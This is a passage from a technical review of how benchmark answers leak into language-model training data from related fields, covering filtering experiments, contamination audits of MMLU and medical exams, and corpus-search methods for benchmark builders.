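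Two hundred questions may be too few. Suppose that adding psychology changes the model's choice on 40 of them. Chance alone could often move the score by several points, so a gap would have to exceed about 6 points to be statistically significant. With 800 questions and the same rate of changes, the threshold would be about 3 points. GPT-4 has already written 100 extra BrainBench questions in a largely automatic process, so researchers could enlarge the test without asking neuroscientists to write every question.

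A gain from training on psychology papers would not necessarily mean leakage. If those papers stopped at 2022, like the neuroscience ones, they could hardly report results from 2023, so the model would be predicting the cedar study from earlier work on similar subjects.

To measure leakage, the researchers could take newer psychology papers that restate the BrainBench findings and add those covering a random half of the questions to one model's training data. A second model would get the papers for the other half. Both would train on about the same amount of psychology, but only one would have trained on the answer to any given question. The difference in performance between the model trained on a question's answer and the one that wasn't, averaged over all questions, would show how much the restatements contribute. The *Hubble* models were trained using a similar random design.

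### Judging research in eight social sciences

The best available comparison between disciplines tests a different ability, which is predicting the prestige of the journal that published a study. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced each article to a short pitch that gave its research question and theoretical framing but no methods, results, authors or journal name. Models then placed each one in one of four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair or limited. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. All the test articles appeared after June 2025.

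For each of eight fields, the researchers fine-tuned three models on between 2,094 and 5,593 other pitches labelled with the correct tier. They also fine-tuned a larger model, GPT-4.1, on management alone. They then tested all four management-trained models on the other seven fields without further training. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Field tested | Best model trained on that field | GPT-4.1, trained on management | GPT-4.1-nano, trained on management | Qwen3-30B, trained on management | Qwen3-4B, trained on management |
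|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 59.2 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 58.3 | 59.2 |
| Psychology | 85.5 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Economics | 69.5 | 43.5 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 36.0 |
| Communication | 67.5 | 31.5 | 33.0 | 29.0 | 31.0 |
| Sociology | 65.5 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 | 33.5 |
| Political science | 58.5 | 40.0 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 37.0 |
| Business and finance | 55.5 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Public administration | 55.0 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
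| Average without management | 65.3 | 37.9 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 32.4 |

Moving from management to other fields cost GPT-4.1 17.1 points on average. GPT-4.1-nano lost 24.4, Qwen3-30B lost 25.0 and Qwen3-4B lost 26.8.

These drops partly reflect how hard the other fields are, so it helps to compare each model with its own scores before training. On the seven other fields, untrained GPT-4.1-nano averaged 25.9%, Qwen3-30B 27.6% and Qwen3-4B 25.0%. Training on management raised these averages by about 6 to 7 points, compared with gains of 33 to 37 points when the training and test disciplines were the same. Roughly a fifth of the benefit carried over, even though the instructions and the four possible answers were the same in every field.

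One reason may be that a journal's correct tier depends on the discipline. The researchers rank *Information, Communication & Society* as a strong journal in communication but only a fair one in sociology, so the same article would have a different correct tier in each test. Subject matter may also indicate the tier within a field. Several of the psychology journals specialise in topics such as religion, ageing or happiness, and a model that learns which topics belong to which tier could score well in psychology without learning anything useful for other fields. Gong and colleagues suggest that psychology's high score may instead reflect its unusually standardised publishing conventions, but they did not test either explanation.

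Training on management did not reliably help most in the fields that look closest to it. The three smaller models did no better than guessing on public administration, an obviously related field, and did best on political science. Only GPT-4.1 did well on psychology. Qwen3-30B scored slightly lower on it after management training than before (30.0% against 31.5%), even though the management journals include the *Journal of Applied Psychology* and *Personnel Psychology*.

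Gong and colleagues conclude that transfer depended more on the size of the model than on how similar the fields appeared. This gets some support from a further test, in which they shortened the management pitches to brief statements of an idea. GPT-4.1's score fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model seems to have relied more on the wording of the pitches it was trained on, which would also explain why it did poorly on other disciplines.

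Still, the conclusion rests mostly on one large model. The three smaller models differ in size, and their averages on the other fields are within a point of each other. The field-by-field comparison with untrained models leaves out GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1 may already have been better at this task before training. The researchers did not measure how close the fields are, and they call this part of the study exploratory. With seven fields and a margin of error of about 7 points on each score, they could easily have missed a moderate effect of closeness.

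This test shows how far practice at a task in one discipline helps with the same task in another. Leaked findings played no part, because the pitches left out the results and the correct answer was a journal's standing. Practice at choosing among lettered options would probably carry over better, since that format works the same way in psychology and neuroscience.

### Removing a field and keeping its neighbours

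Researchers have also removed a subject from the training text to see what a model can still learn about it from the rest. Most of them want to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, so their experiments were not designed to measure leakage into benchmarks. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing related fields. Its researchers trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They removed only the articles that Wikipedia's classifier had labelled as biology (3.7% of the text) for one model, and also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment for another.

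The second model was worse at predicting biology articles, so the first had learned something about biology from the related articles. Some of those articles presumably contained a lot of biology, because the researchers gave each article only its highest-scoring label, and a page about a disease may be labelled medicine even if it describes the biology in detail. Removing biology also made the first model worse at predicting articles in the related fields, so training on biology articles helps with those fields too.

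Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia. The model whose training data included the related articles needed 85 million tokens of biology, while the one trained without them needed 92 million. By this rough measure, the three related fields substituted for only about 7 million tokens of biology. These figures measure text prediction, so they don't show whether the advantage came from vocabulary or from facts. The models were too small for the researchers to test them usefully on benchmark questions.

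*DETER* (2026) reports similar damage to a neighbouring field. Its method suppresses medical knowledge during pre-training, instead of only deleting medical text. The loss on correct answers rose most for medical questions, less for biology questions and far less for general ones. Since the biology text stayed in the training data, the effect on biology suggests that some of what a model learns applies to both subjects. The result does not show which medical facts a model could recover from biology.

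Results like these depend on where researchers draw the line between fields. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) bases its definition of medicine mostly on the topics of three medical tests. The definition includes neurology and human physiology but excludes psychology, psychiatry and non-medical genetics. A filter based on it could remove a report on memory loss after a stroke but keep the psychology review of the cedar study.

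In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used larger models and did test them on a specialised benchmark. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a technical list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents in a shorter final stage and restored those it classified as ordinary biology.

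The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on specialised biology that could be misused. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions. One left out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other was a cloze test without answer options.

On the cloze test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though a method that suppresses knowledge after training lowered those scores slightly further. The filter caused no overall decline on tests unrelated to biology. The filtered models answered a separate set of biology questions well when the prompt included an abstract containing the answer, which shows that they could understand the material even though they had not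 learned the facts.

So the rest of the corpus, including its general science, did not supply the missing answers. This is encouraging for a benchmark builder, but the filter selected documents by their words, regardless of discipline. It removed medical reviews and news stories with two of the listed terms along with the biology papers. The experiment therefore shows the effect of removing likely leaks from every field. A builder who removed only neuroscience journals would leave the review of the cedar study in place, and that review would still affect the score.

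To lower the scores further, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite specialised biology papers so that they contained false information, then trained the filtered models on them. One set of rewrites hid the errors from non-experts, and another changed the text radically and kept referring to school-level cell biology. The researchers expected this training to make the models even less accurate on WMDP-Bio, but it often made them more accurate.

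Some true facts may have survived the rewriting, especially in the subtler set. O'Brien and colleagues suspect instead that biology-themed text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. If they are right, topical text can raise a specialised score even when its content is false. That would fit the experiment on Persian facts, where topical knowledge helped models reject implausible answers.

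## Why are some subfields more exposed than others?

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering on a whole benchmark, but a leak may affect only some subfields. Psychologists write far more about sleep and memory than about ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into a neuron, so psychology papers probably reveal more answers to neuroscience questions about sleep than about ion channels. How much a subfield's score rises depends on how many of its questions have leaked and how much each leak helps.

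### A simple model

Call a question exposed if the training text includes an answer-bearing passage for it, meaning a passage from which a reader could answer the question. If $e$ is the share of a subfield's questions that are exposed, and $g$ is the average gain in accuracy on those questions, leakage inflates the subfield's score by

$$I = e \times g$$

Suppose psychology papers expose 40% of a benchmark's questions about sleep but only 5% of those about ion channels, and exposure raises accuracy on the exposed questions by 10 percentage points in both subfields. The sleep score rises by 0.40 × 10 = 4 percentage points, and the ion-channel score by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points.

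The gain on exposed questions depends on how many of them the model would otherwise get wrong. If it would answer 60% correctly without the leak, and the leak corrects a quarter of its mistakes, the gain is 0.25 × 40 = 10 points. If it would answer 95% correctly, the same leak adds only 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 points. A gain of 1.25 points on 40% of the questions raises the score by 0.5 points, the same as for the ion-channel questions, even though eight times as many questions are exposed.

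A released model may score 95% because of leaks, so the high score doesn't show that leaks added little. A model that would have scored 60% without them reaches 95% if 90% of the questions are exposed and it answers 99% of those correctly.

The equation leaves out any benefit to unexposed questions, like the improvement Spiesberger and colleagues saw on held-out MuSR stories. A subfield's score could therefore rise even if $e$ were zero, though this matters less for factual questions.

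### What changes exposure and gain

Six features of a subfield could plausibly change one or both factors. Researchers have partly measured some of these effects, but not by comparing neighbouring subfields of one benchmark.

| Feature of the subfield | Factor it would change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Large volume of related text | Both | Measured for recall of references |
| Findings repeated across disciplines | Both | Effect of repetition measured; role of other disciplines conjectured |
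| Open access | Exposure | Conjectured |
| Standard terminology | Gain | Conjectured |
| Exams that circulate online | Exposure | Measured for copied questions |
| Questions that ask for recall | Gain | Measured as a correlation |

The best evidence on volume comes from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad ones with millions of published works to narrow ones with fewer than 50. Each reference received a score based on whether its title, authors, year and other details were correct. For 16 models of known size, the researchers fitted the equation

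$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} W + \gamma)$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in the model, $W$ is the number of works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other letters are fitted constants. Model size and the number of works together explained 60% of the variation in quality. On average, topics with ten times as many works had scores about 0.08 higher. The S-shape also implies a ceiling effect like the one in the simple model. A tenfold larger literature would help about five times as much at a quality of 0.5 as at 0.95.

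The number of works is only a proxy for the amount of training text, and, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, it also reflects how much there is to know. Ten thousand papers on sleep might each report a different finding, in which case a question about any one of them would be no more exposed than a question from a small field. The models also chose which references to list, so they could list the most famous works, while a benchmark's questions may be about obscure ones.

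A subfield may be more exposed when related fields repeat its specific facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the more often a fact appeared in OLMo's training text, the more likely the model was to recall it, and that this relationship emerged early in training. A finding that psychologists, psychiatrists and education researchers all cite should appear more often than one that interests only neuroscientists. This last point is conjecture, because the study counted how often facts appeared, not which disciplines repeated them.

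Open access should increase exposure, since developers can collect free papers more easily than paywalled ones. The effect may be smaller than it seems, because abstracts are usually free and often state the main result, which is enough to answer a question like the cedar one. Open access would matter more for questions about methods or secondary results.

A subfield could be more exposed if it shares standard terminology with related fields, because a model can more easily connect a passage with a test question. If psychologists and neuroscientists both call a procedure "targeted memory reactivation", a model that learned a finding under that name should be able to apply it in the test. If psychologists call it "sleep cueing" instead, the model may have learned the result but fail to apply it. Shared names also make the passage easier for a benchmark builder to find, so a subfield with inconsistent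 names could have less leakage in total but more that a search would miss.

There is direct evidence of exposure for exam questions that circulate online. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, searched the web for benchmark questions and checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. They found 29.1% of the questions in MMLU and 45.8% of those in C-Eval, a Chinese test. Both benchmarks come from academic exams. The figure was 1.1% for Winogrande, whose questions people wrote from scratch.

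*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast with an exact search of DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte web corpus. It counted a question as "dirty" if at least 80% of the question's 50-character sequences appeared in the corpus. Of the MMLU questions sampled, 27.7% were dirty, but none were in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written to be hard to look up. In 82.6% of the dirty cases across all the benchmarks, a page gave the correct answer in the benchmark's own format.

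These are cases of direct contamination, so they show only that exam questions spread. Leakage from a related field would occur if, for example, a psychology course set the same question about the hippocampus as a neuroscience course. Neither search recorded how often that happens.

A leaked passage should help models more with recall questions than with calculation questions, because a passage can state a fact but rarely works through a problem with the same numbers. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) divides MMLU's 57 subjects into those that mostly need stored knowledge and those that need computation or logic. It compares the probabilities that models gave to answers with how common related phrases were in their training text. The link was generally stronger for the knowledge subjects, but the difference was clearest with three-word phrases, and the two groups were about equal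 with five-word phrases.

### Audits of MMLU by subject

Li and colleagues also compared accuracy on matched and unmatched questions in MMLU's four broad categories. The table shows Llama 2 70B's accuracy on questions that they found online with the answer and on those they did not find. The last column gives the number of Llama models, out of seven, that did better on the matched questions.

| Category | Not found | Found with answer | Difference | Models that did better |
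|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 65.8% | 79.3% | +13.5 pp | 7 of 7 |
| STEM | 57.2% | 61.5% | +4.3 pp | 4 of 7 |
| Social science | 81.1% | 80.2% | −1.0 pp | 1 of 7 |
| Other | 73.1% | 69.0% | −4.2 pp | 0 of 7 |

Training on a question and its answer should not make a model worse at that question, so the negative differences in the last category, which includes medicine and business, suggest that the matched questions there are harder than the rest. Differences in difficulty can also raise the figure, and some of the 13.5 points in the humanities may exist because the matched questions are easier. Godey and colleagues had the same problem with newer models.

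The contrast between the humanities and STEM fits the idea that leaks help more with recall than with calculation. The "Other" category doesn't fit, because medical and business questions also depend heavily on recall. The difficulty of those questions could be hiding a gain, but we can't tell from the table.

In a more recent audit, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for nine questions from each of the 57 subjects. They flagged a question if the search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 18.1% of questions in STEM, 12.7% in professional subjects, 12.1% in social sciences and 10.3% in the humanities. Philosophy had the highest rate, with six of its nine questions flagged, followed by anatomy with five.

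With only nine questions, the true rate for philosophy could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. Even so, the variation between subjects is probably real. If every subject had the overall rate of 13.8%, chance would give only one or two of the 57 subjects four or more flagged questions, but six had that many. One of them was electrical engineering, whose questions Godey and colleagues had found on an exam-practice website.

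Reddy and Karmakar then estimated how much contamination inflated the scores, using a version of the exposure-times-gain model. They multiplied each category's flagged rate by its reported accuracy and by a fixed 0.4. For STEM, this gives 0.181 × 0.74 × 0.4, or 5.4 points. In effect, they assumed, without measuring it, that a leak adds about 30 points to accuracy on flagged questions. In the earlier audit, Llama 2 70B scored only 2.8 points higher on the matched MMLU questions than on the unmatched ones.

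The choice of gain can change which subjects look most inflated. In Reddy and Karmakar's estimates, STEM has more inflation than the humanities, 5.4 points against 3.0. Replacing their fixed gain with the differences for Llama 2 70B gives 0.181 × 4.3 ≈ 0.8 points for STEM and 0.103 × 13.5 ≈ 1.4 for the humanities. Neither figure is a good estimate, because the calculation combines two audits with different search methods and the differences it uses include difficulty. But it does show that subjects with more matched questions do not necessarily have more inflation.

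Reddy and Karmakar also tested whether wording mattered by having GPT-4o rewrite 100 other questions from six subjects so that each described its main topic indirectly instead of naming it. Average accuracy across six models fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, but by only 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in history. They take this to confirm the web search results, because many philosophy questions had been flagged. However, the ethics questions came from Moral Scenarios, which is a separate MMLU subject from philosophy, and law belongs to the professional category, whose flagged rate was slightly below average.

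An indirect description can also make a question harder for a model that has never seen the original. A legal question, for example, may become ambiguous without the legal term. The reported figures are also inconsistent. Each subject supplied about the same number of questions, so the overall drop should be close to the average of the six subject drops, but that average is about 11 points and the overall drop is given as 7.0. The results suggest that wording matters more in some subjects than in others, but they are weak evidence that leaks are the reason.

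### Medical benchmarks

Medicine should be a good place to study subfields because its exams already divide questions by specialty. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions in ten medical areas, taken from public datasets. Medical experts wrote out the reasoning steps that each answer requires. The researchers scored models separately on their final answers and on how many of the experts' steps their explanations covered.

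One study used the outputs of eleven models to estimate the share of questions that were contaminated for each. The share was zero for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, 11.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, 25.2% for MedGemma-27B and below 8% for each of the other eight. So exposure depends on the developer's training data as well as on the subfield, and a single exposure figure for a subfield such as pharmacology would be wrong for most models. The study didn't report these shares by medical area.

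In a repeat of the test on 200 questions that appeared uncontaminated, answer accuracy fell noticeably for a few models, including MedGemma and Llama-3.3, but reasoning scores hardly changed. If the 200 questions had just been harder, accuracy should have fallen for all the models, so the drop for the two with the highest estimates points to leakage.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that contamination has little influence on the reasoning scores. That is reasonable for copied questions, since the experts' explanations were new. But a textbook on diagnosing a disease could teach the same steps in other words, and it would help with all 500 questions, whether or not they had leaked. A stable reasoning score is therefore weaker evidence against indirect leakage than against copying.

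Heavy contamination also didn't guarantee a high score. MedGemma answered 38.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 49.0% for HuatuoGPT, which had no detected contamination.

*OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 open models on 326,100 medical questions, nearly all in Chinese. Most of the questions came from exams at four levels, from the licence to practise medicine up to chief physician, the most senior grade. The best models often scored higher on the chief-physician exams than on the licensing exams. Bi and colleagues argue that memorisation doesn't easily explain this, because people discuss senior exams less often and those exams are less likely to be in training data.

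They had no access to the training data, though, so they could not check that the senior exams were less exposed. They also say in one place that the Chinese questions came from publicly released practice materials and past exam archives, and in another that the questions were not widely available online. Even rarely copied exams could still leak indirectly if they test findings that specialist journals and clinical guidelines often repeat.

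Question style is another possible explanation. Chief-physician questions average 278 tokens and licensing questions 156, so the senior ones may give a model more clues. Bi and colleagues suggest that the senior exams reward long chains of reasoning, which would suit models trained for reasoning. But the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 beat the 671-billion one by 13.3 points on the senior exams and lost to it by 3.7 on the licensing exams. The senior score minus the licensing score was therefore 17 points higher for the smaller version. A property of the exams alone, such as difficulty, can't explain that difference.

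Exam dates don't settle the question either. Of 168 models with complete results, 157 scored higher on licensing exams from 2021–2024 than on those from 2017–2020, with averages of 46.9% and 39.6%. If models were mainly recalling old questions, we would expect higher scores on the older exams, which have had longer to spread. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the later exams may have been easier and that they can't rule out contamination.

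### Other reasons for a high subfield score

If a model scores 85% on sleep and 70% on ion channels, 4 points of the sleep score could come from leakage, or none could. Even without leakage, the sleep score could be higher because the questions are easier, their wrong options are less convincing, or the model knows more about sleep.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 MMLU test questions from the answers of 1,000 open models. A question's subject alone predicted 13.5% of the variation in difficulty. Most of the variation was between questions within the same subject, so models could score high on a subfield with 40 questions because the question writers happened to choose easy ones.

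Questions were also harder when the best wrong option closely resembled the right one, and easier when the right option resembled the question more than the wrong ones did. Mistakes in the answer key vary by subject too. Among the questions that other researchers had rechecked, 7.0% of those outside STEM and 4.7% of those within it were faulty. Even a model that knows its subject will lose marks on such questions, and more in some subfields than in others.

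These difficulty estimates can't cleanly separate easy questions from leaked ones, because a question also looks easy if it was in many models' training data. Paquin and Jain partly checked for this by estimating difficulty separately from 99 early models and 606 recent ones. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83, compared with an expected maximum of 0.97. The order of difficulty therefore stayed mostly stable as training corpora grew, but questions that had already leaked into the early models' training data would look easy in both sets.

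Real competence is often the simplest explanation for a high score in a subfield. Across the 1,000 models, ability in STEM and ability in other subjects correlated at 0.965, so a model that does well in one usually does well in the other. Some models trained for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, were exceptions and did better in STEM than their other results would suggest. A developer's emphasis on reasoning can raise scores in one group of subjects without leaking any answers. Psychology also came out well ahead in Gong and colleagues' test of journal prestige, which leaked findings did not affect.

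Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, come close to inferring leakage from scores alone. They compared 158 benchmarks by how much room for improvement recent models had left, and found the least room in tests of subject knowledge, which they attribute to contamination. GSM8K, the school mathematics test, is a counterexample. It had about half as much room left as MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but Xu and colleagues found only 0.2% of its questions in their search of DCLM-baseline, compared with 16.2% of MMLU-Pro's. Reworded copies could have escaped the search, but the practice effect that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured is a more likely reason for models' high GSM8K scores.

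## How can a benchmark builder search related corpora before release?

Before release, a benchmark builder can check directly whether a subfield's questions have leaked, which a high score can't show. The builder lists the related fields, collects their text, searches it for each item's facts as well as its wording, judges the matches, and decides what to do about items whose answers turn up.

Most methods come from model developers' decontamination work, where a wrong deletion does little harm. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) tested cleaning rules on 16 collections of mathematics problems. Even the most aggressive rule deleted less than 1% of the 1.67 million problems, though most of the deletions that reviewers checked were wrong. Such errors matter more to a benchmark builder, who would lose half of a 400-question benchmark by wrongly discarding 200 questions.

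### Collecting the text

Shared vocabulary or citation counts can suggest which fields to search, but they describe whole fields, and a leak concerns a single finding. The question-writers can add to the list of fields by noting who else would want to know the result behind each question. For the cedar question, those people would include psychologists who study memory, sleep doctors and education researchers.

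The builder then needs each field's papers, preprints, reviews, textbooks and exam banks. Open training corpora are also worth searching, because they contain blogs and forum posts that a list of publications would miss. Elazar and colleagues released tools for searching the ten corpora they studied. Two of these, S2ORC (11.2 million documents) and peS2o (8.2 million), consist of academic papers. The tools use a keyword index that accepts combined conditions, so a builder could search for every document that contains "sleep", "recall" and at least one of "smell", "odour" and "scent".

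Benchmarks built from exams need this search as much as those built from papers. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training set of biomedical papers and checks which medical tests could overlap with it. The answers in BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering test, come from documents in PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts, so the training set could include a question's source. MedQA and MedMCQA come from medical exams, and the paper concludes that their sources provide "no lexical path" to the training text. The wording may not overlap, but if an exam asks about a drug's side effect, dozens of papers may state the answer, and the 13-gram filter the paper describes would leave them in.

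### Writing the queries

The cedar question makes a poor query by itself, because it doesn't contain the finding. A builder could write four queries for each item:

- the question together with its right answer;
- the sentence in the source paper that reports the result;
- a plain statement of the finding, such as "A smell from a study session, released again during deep sleep, helps people recall what they had learned weakly";
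- the same statement in the vocabulary of each related field, with terms such as "odour cueing" or "targeted memory reactivation".

Searching for the source sentence would find the quotation in the paper on study habits, and searching for the plain statements should find the review article. Developers' searches often leave out the answer. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two NVIDIA models, describes an unusually thorough search, but that search compares only problem statements. The report acknowledges that this can miss training text that shares a benchmark's answers.

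### What string matching finds

The results of string matching depend heavily on its settings. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) compared four n-gram methods on 13 benchmarks, using seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. Each method gives a test item a score between 0 and 1. In one method, the score is the fraction of the item's tokens that lie inside a matching n-gram, so an item with 24 matching tokens out of 60 scores 0.4. Researchers must then choose the score above which an item counts as contaminated.

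Singh and colleagues made this choice with a procedure they call ConTAM. For each possible cut-off, they calculated the estimated performance gain,

$$\text{EPG} = A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{clean}}$$

where $A_{\text{all}}$ is the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark and $A_{\text{clean}}$ its accuracy on the items below the cut-off. They picked the cut-off where this gain was largest relative to its standard error, on the reasoning that a good method should flag the items on which a model has an unfair advantage.

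On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 33.8% of the items had at least one match of 10 tokens, and 67.9% had at least one of 8. The estimated gain was also higher with the shorter matches, so Singh and colleagues argue that requiring 10 tokens had missed real contamination. Ignoring phrases that occur only once in the corpus also caused items to be missed, while allowing a few mismatched tokens made almost no difference. The most reliable method counted only the longest match in each item, which avoids adding up stock phrases from unrelated documents. It detected a significant gain for 54 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other methods.

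The estimated gain is an imperfect guide, because a method that happens to flag easy questions will also appear to work well. PIQA has a further problem because its scores depend on the probability a model assigns to the text of each answer. Singh and colleagues suspect that in such tests any familiar phrase in the right answer could help, even if it came from an unrelated page. A builder should therefore try several settings and report them, since the estimate for the same benchmark and corpus can be 34% or 68% contaminated depending on the settings.

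Even a search for two-word matches would not connect the cedar question to the quotation. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for 8-token matches that gives rare phrases more weight, and warns that this search will miss paraphrased or translated items.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such filters miss. They applied the published filters of several model developers to pairs of training texts and test problems that they had confirmed as semantic duplicates. The test problems came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and CodeForces, a harder set from programming competitions. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each filter removed.

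| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: match of 50 characters | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3: match of 13 words or tokens | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| MinHash, a fast estimate of n-gram overlap, with a 13-gram check | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

These figures may be low partly because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the corpus, which would have removed the easiest duplicates, but the definition of a duplicate matters more. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues classified by type, the two texts posed different problems that needed the same algorithm. String filters were not designed to find such pairs. A restated scientific finding usually keeps some technical terms, such as "hippocampus" and "slow-wave sleep",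 so keyword searches should find restated facts more reliably than string filters found duplicate programming problems, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### Searching for similar words

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that finds phrases resembling a query even if some words differ. The program uses word vectors to measure how similar two words are, and a suffix array, which is an alphabetical index of every position in the corpus, to check quickly whether a phrase occurs. For the query "smell during sleep", it lists words similar to "smell" and drops any that are absent from the corpus. It then extends the remaining words with "during" and its near-synonyms, drops the phrases that never occur, and does the same for "sleep". Without this pruning, the number of phrases to check would grow enormously with the length of the query.

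If $c_i$ is the cosine similarity between the words in position $i$, the similarity of the two phrases is

$$1 - \log_\beta\left(1 + \sum_i \left(\beta^{\,1-c_i} - 1\right)\right)$$

with $\beta$ set to 10,000. The result is close to the similarity of the worst-matching pair of words. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62, for example, because "gold" and "bronze" score 0.63 and "medal" and "medals" 0.85. Extra or missing words lower the score further, but a missing "the" costs little.

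Yoneda and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Their soft search flagged a question if at least 80% of its 10-token sequences had a match in the corpus with a similarity of 0.6 or more. It added 36 questions to the 338 that exact matching had flagged. The researchers read all 36, confirmed 29 and rejected seven as false alarms. Of the 29, 18 were the same question with small changes, such as an extra comma, and 11 were the same problem with different numbers.

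The soft search found about 9% more questions than exact matching, but the additions were still close copies. It compares single words, so it can match "smell" with "odour" but not "U.S." with "United States". It also depends on word order, and the review of the cedar study rearranges the whole sentence. The program would be most useful to a builder who searches with the source sentence, since it would catch lightly edited quotations.

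Searches take less than 0.3 seconds, but the index for FineWeb-Edu occupies 21.6 terabytes and took 54 hours to build. An index of papers from a few related fields would need far less storage and time.

### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues found their duplicates in two stages. They first embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test problem, they took the 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets with the highest cosine similarity to the problem, then selected either the closest 100 or a random 100. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged whether each selected text was a semantic duplicate of the problem, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the texts that Flash flagged.

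Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate among its closest matches, as did 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems. Checking only the single closest text would have found duplicates for 28.4% of the CodeForces problems.

Fewer than 1% of the pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. Xin found that high similarity was a much less reliable sign of duplication in mathematics. In a sample of 80 training problems with possible matches, removing everything at or above 0.80 would have removed 59 problems, and reviewers judged 52 of those removals wrong.

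The two studies used different embedding models, subjects and definitions of a match. Xin's reviewers treated a problem with new numbers and a new answer as a different problem, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues could count it as a semantic duplicate. A similarity cut-off from either study could therefore be badly wrong for neuroscience. The builder should read some matches from each range of similarity to find the level below which real matches become rare.

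Raising the cut-off didn't solve the problem in Xin's tests. The next table compares the rules on collections that Xin set aside for checking. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were real, and recall is the share of real pairs that the rule flagged.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% |
| Exact or n-gram match | 70% | 30% |
| The same, or similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
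| The same, or similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| The same, or similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| Search with a language model as judge | 98% | 98% |

The judge made by far the largest difference. But these recall figures cover only pairs that at least one of the searches found, so a leak that all of them missed doesn't lower any rule's recall.

Embedding large corpora takes a lot of computing power but is feasible. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 processors. At that rate, the 504 gigabytes of peS2o would take about four days. A builder with less computing power could run the keyword search first and embed only the documents it returns.

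### Judging the matches

The judge needs instructions suited to factual content. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* prints the instructions for its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which had to give each pair one of six labels: direct copy, paraphrase, answer leakage, method leakage, style overlap or no contamination. It also rated the importance of removing the training text from 0 to 4. The developers removed text that had one of the first four labels and a rating of at least 3.

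Those labels work well for training problems but less well for prose. "Answer leakage" means that solving the training problem yields the benchmark's answer, so it doesn't fit the review of the cedar study, which contains no problem to solve. "Style overlap" covers text that shares only the topic or "general knowledge", so a judge might give the review that label and let it through.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses an approach that suits factual questions better. It examines AI agents that search the web during medical tests. It measures how much of a question's wording appears on a page, then has a language model decide separately whether the page gives direct evidence for the answer. A benchmark builder could ask a language model whether someone who had read only the passage could choose the right option, and require it to quote the sentence that supports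 its judgement. The quote would let people check a flagged passage in seconds.

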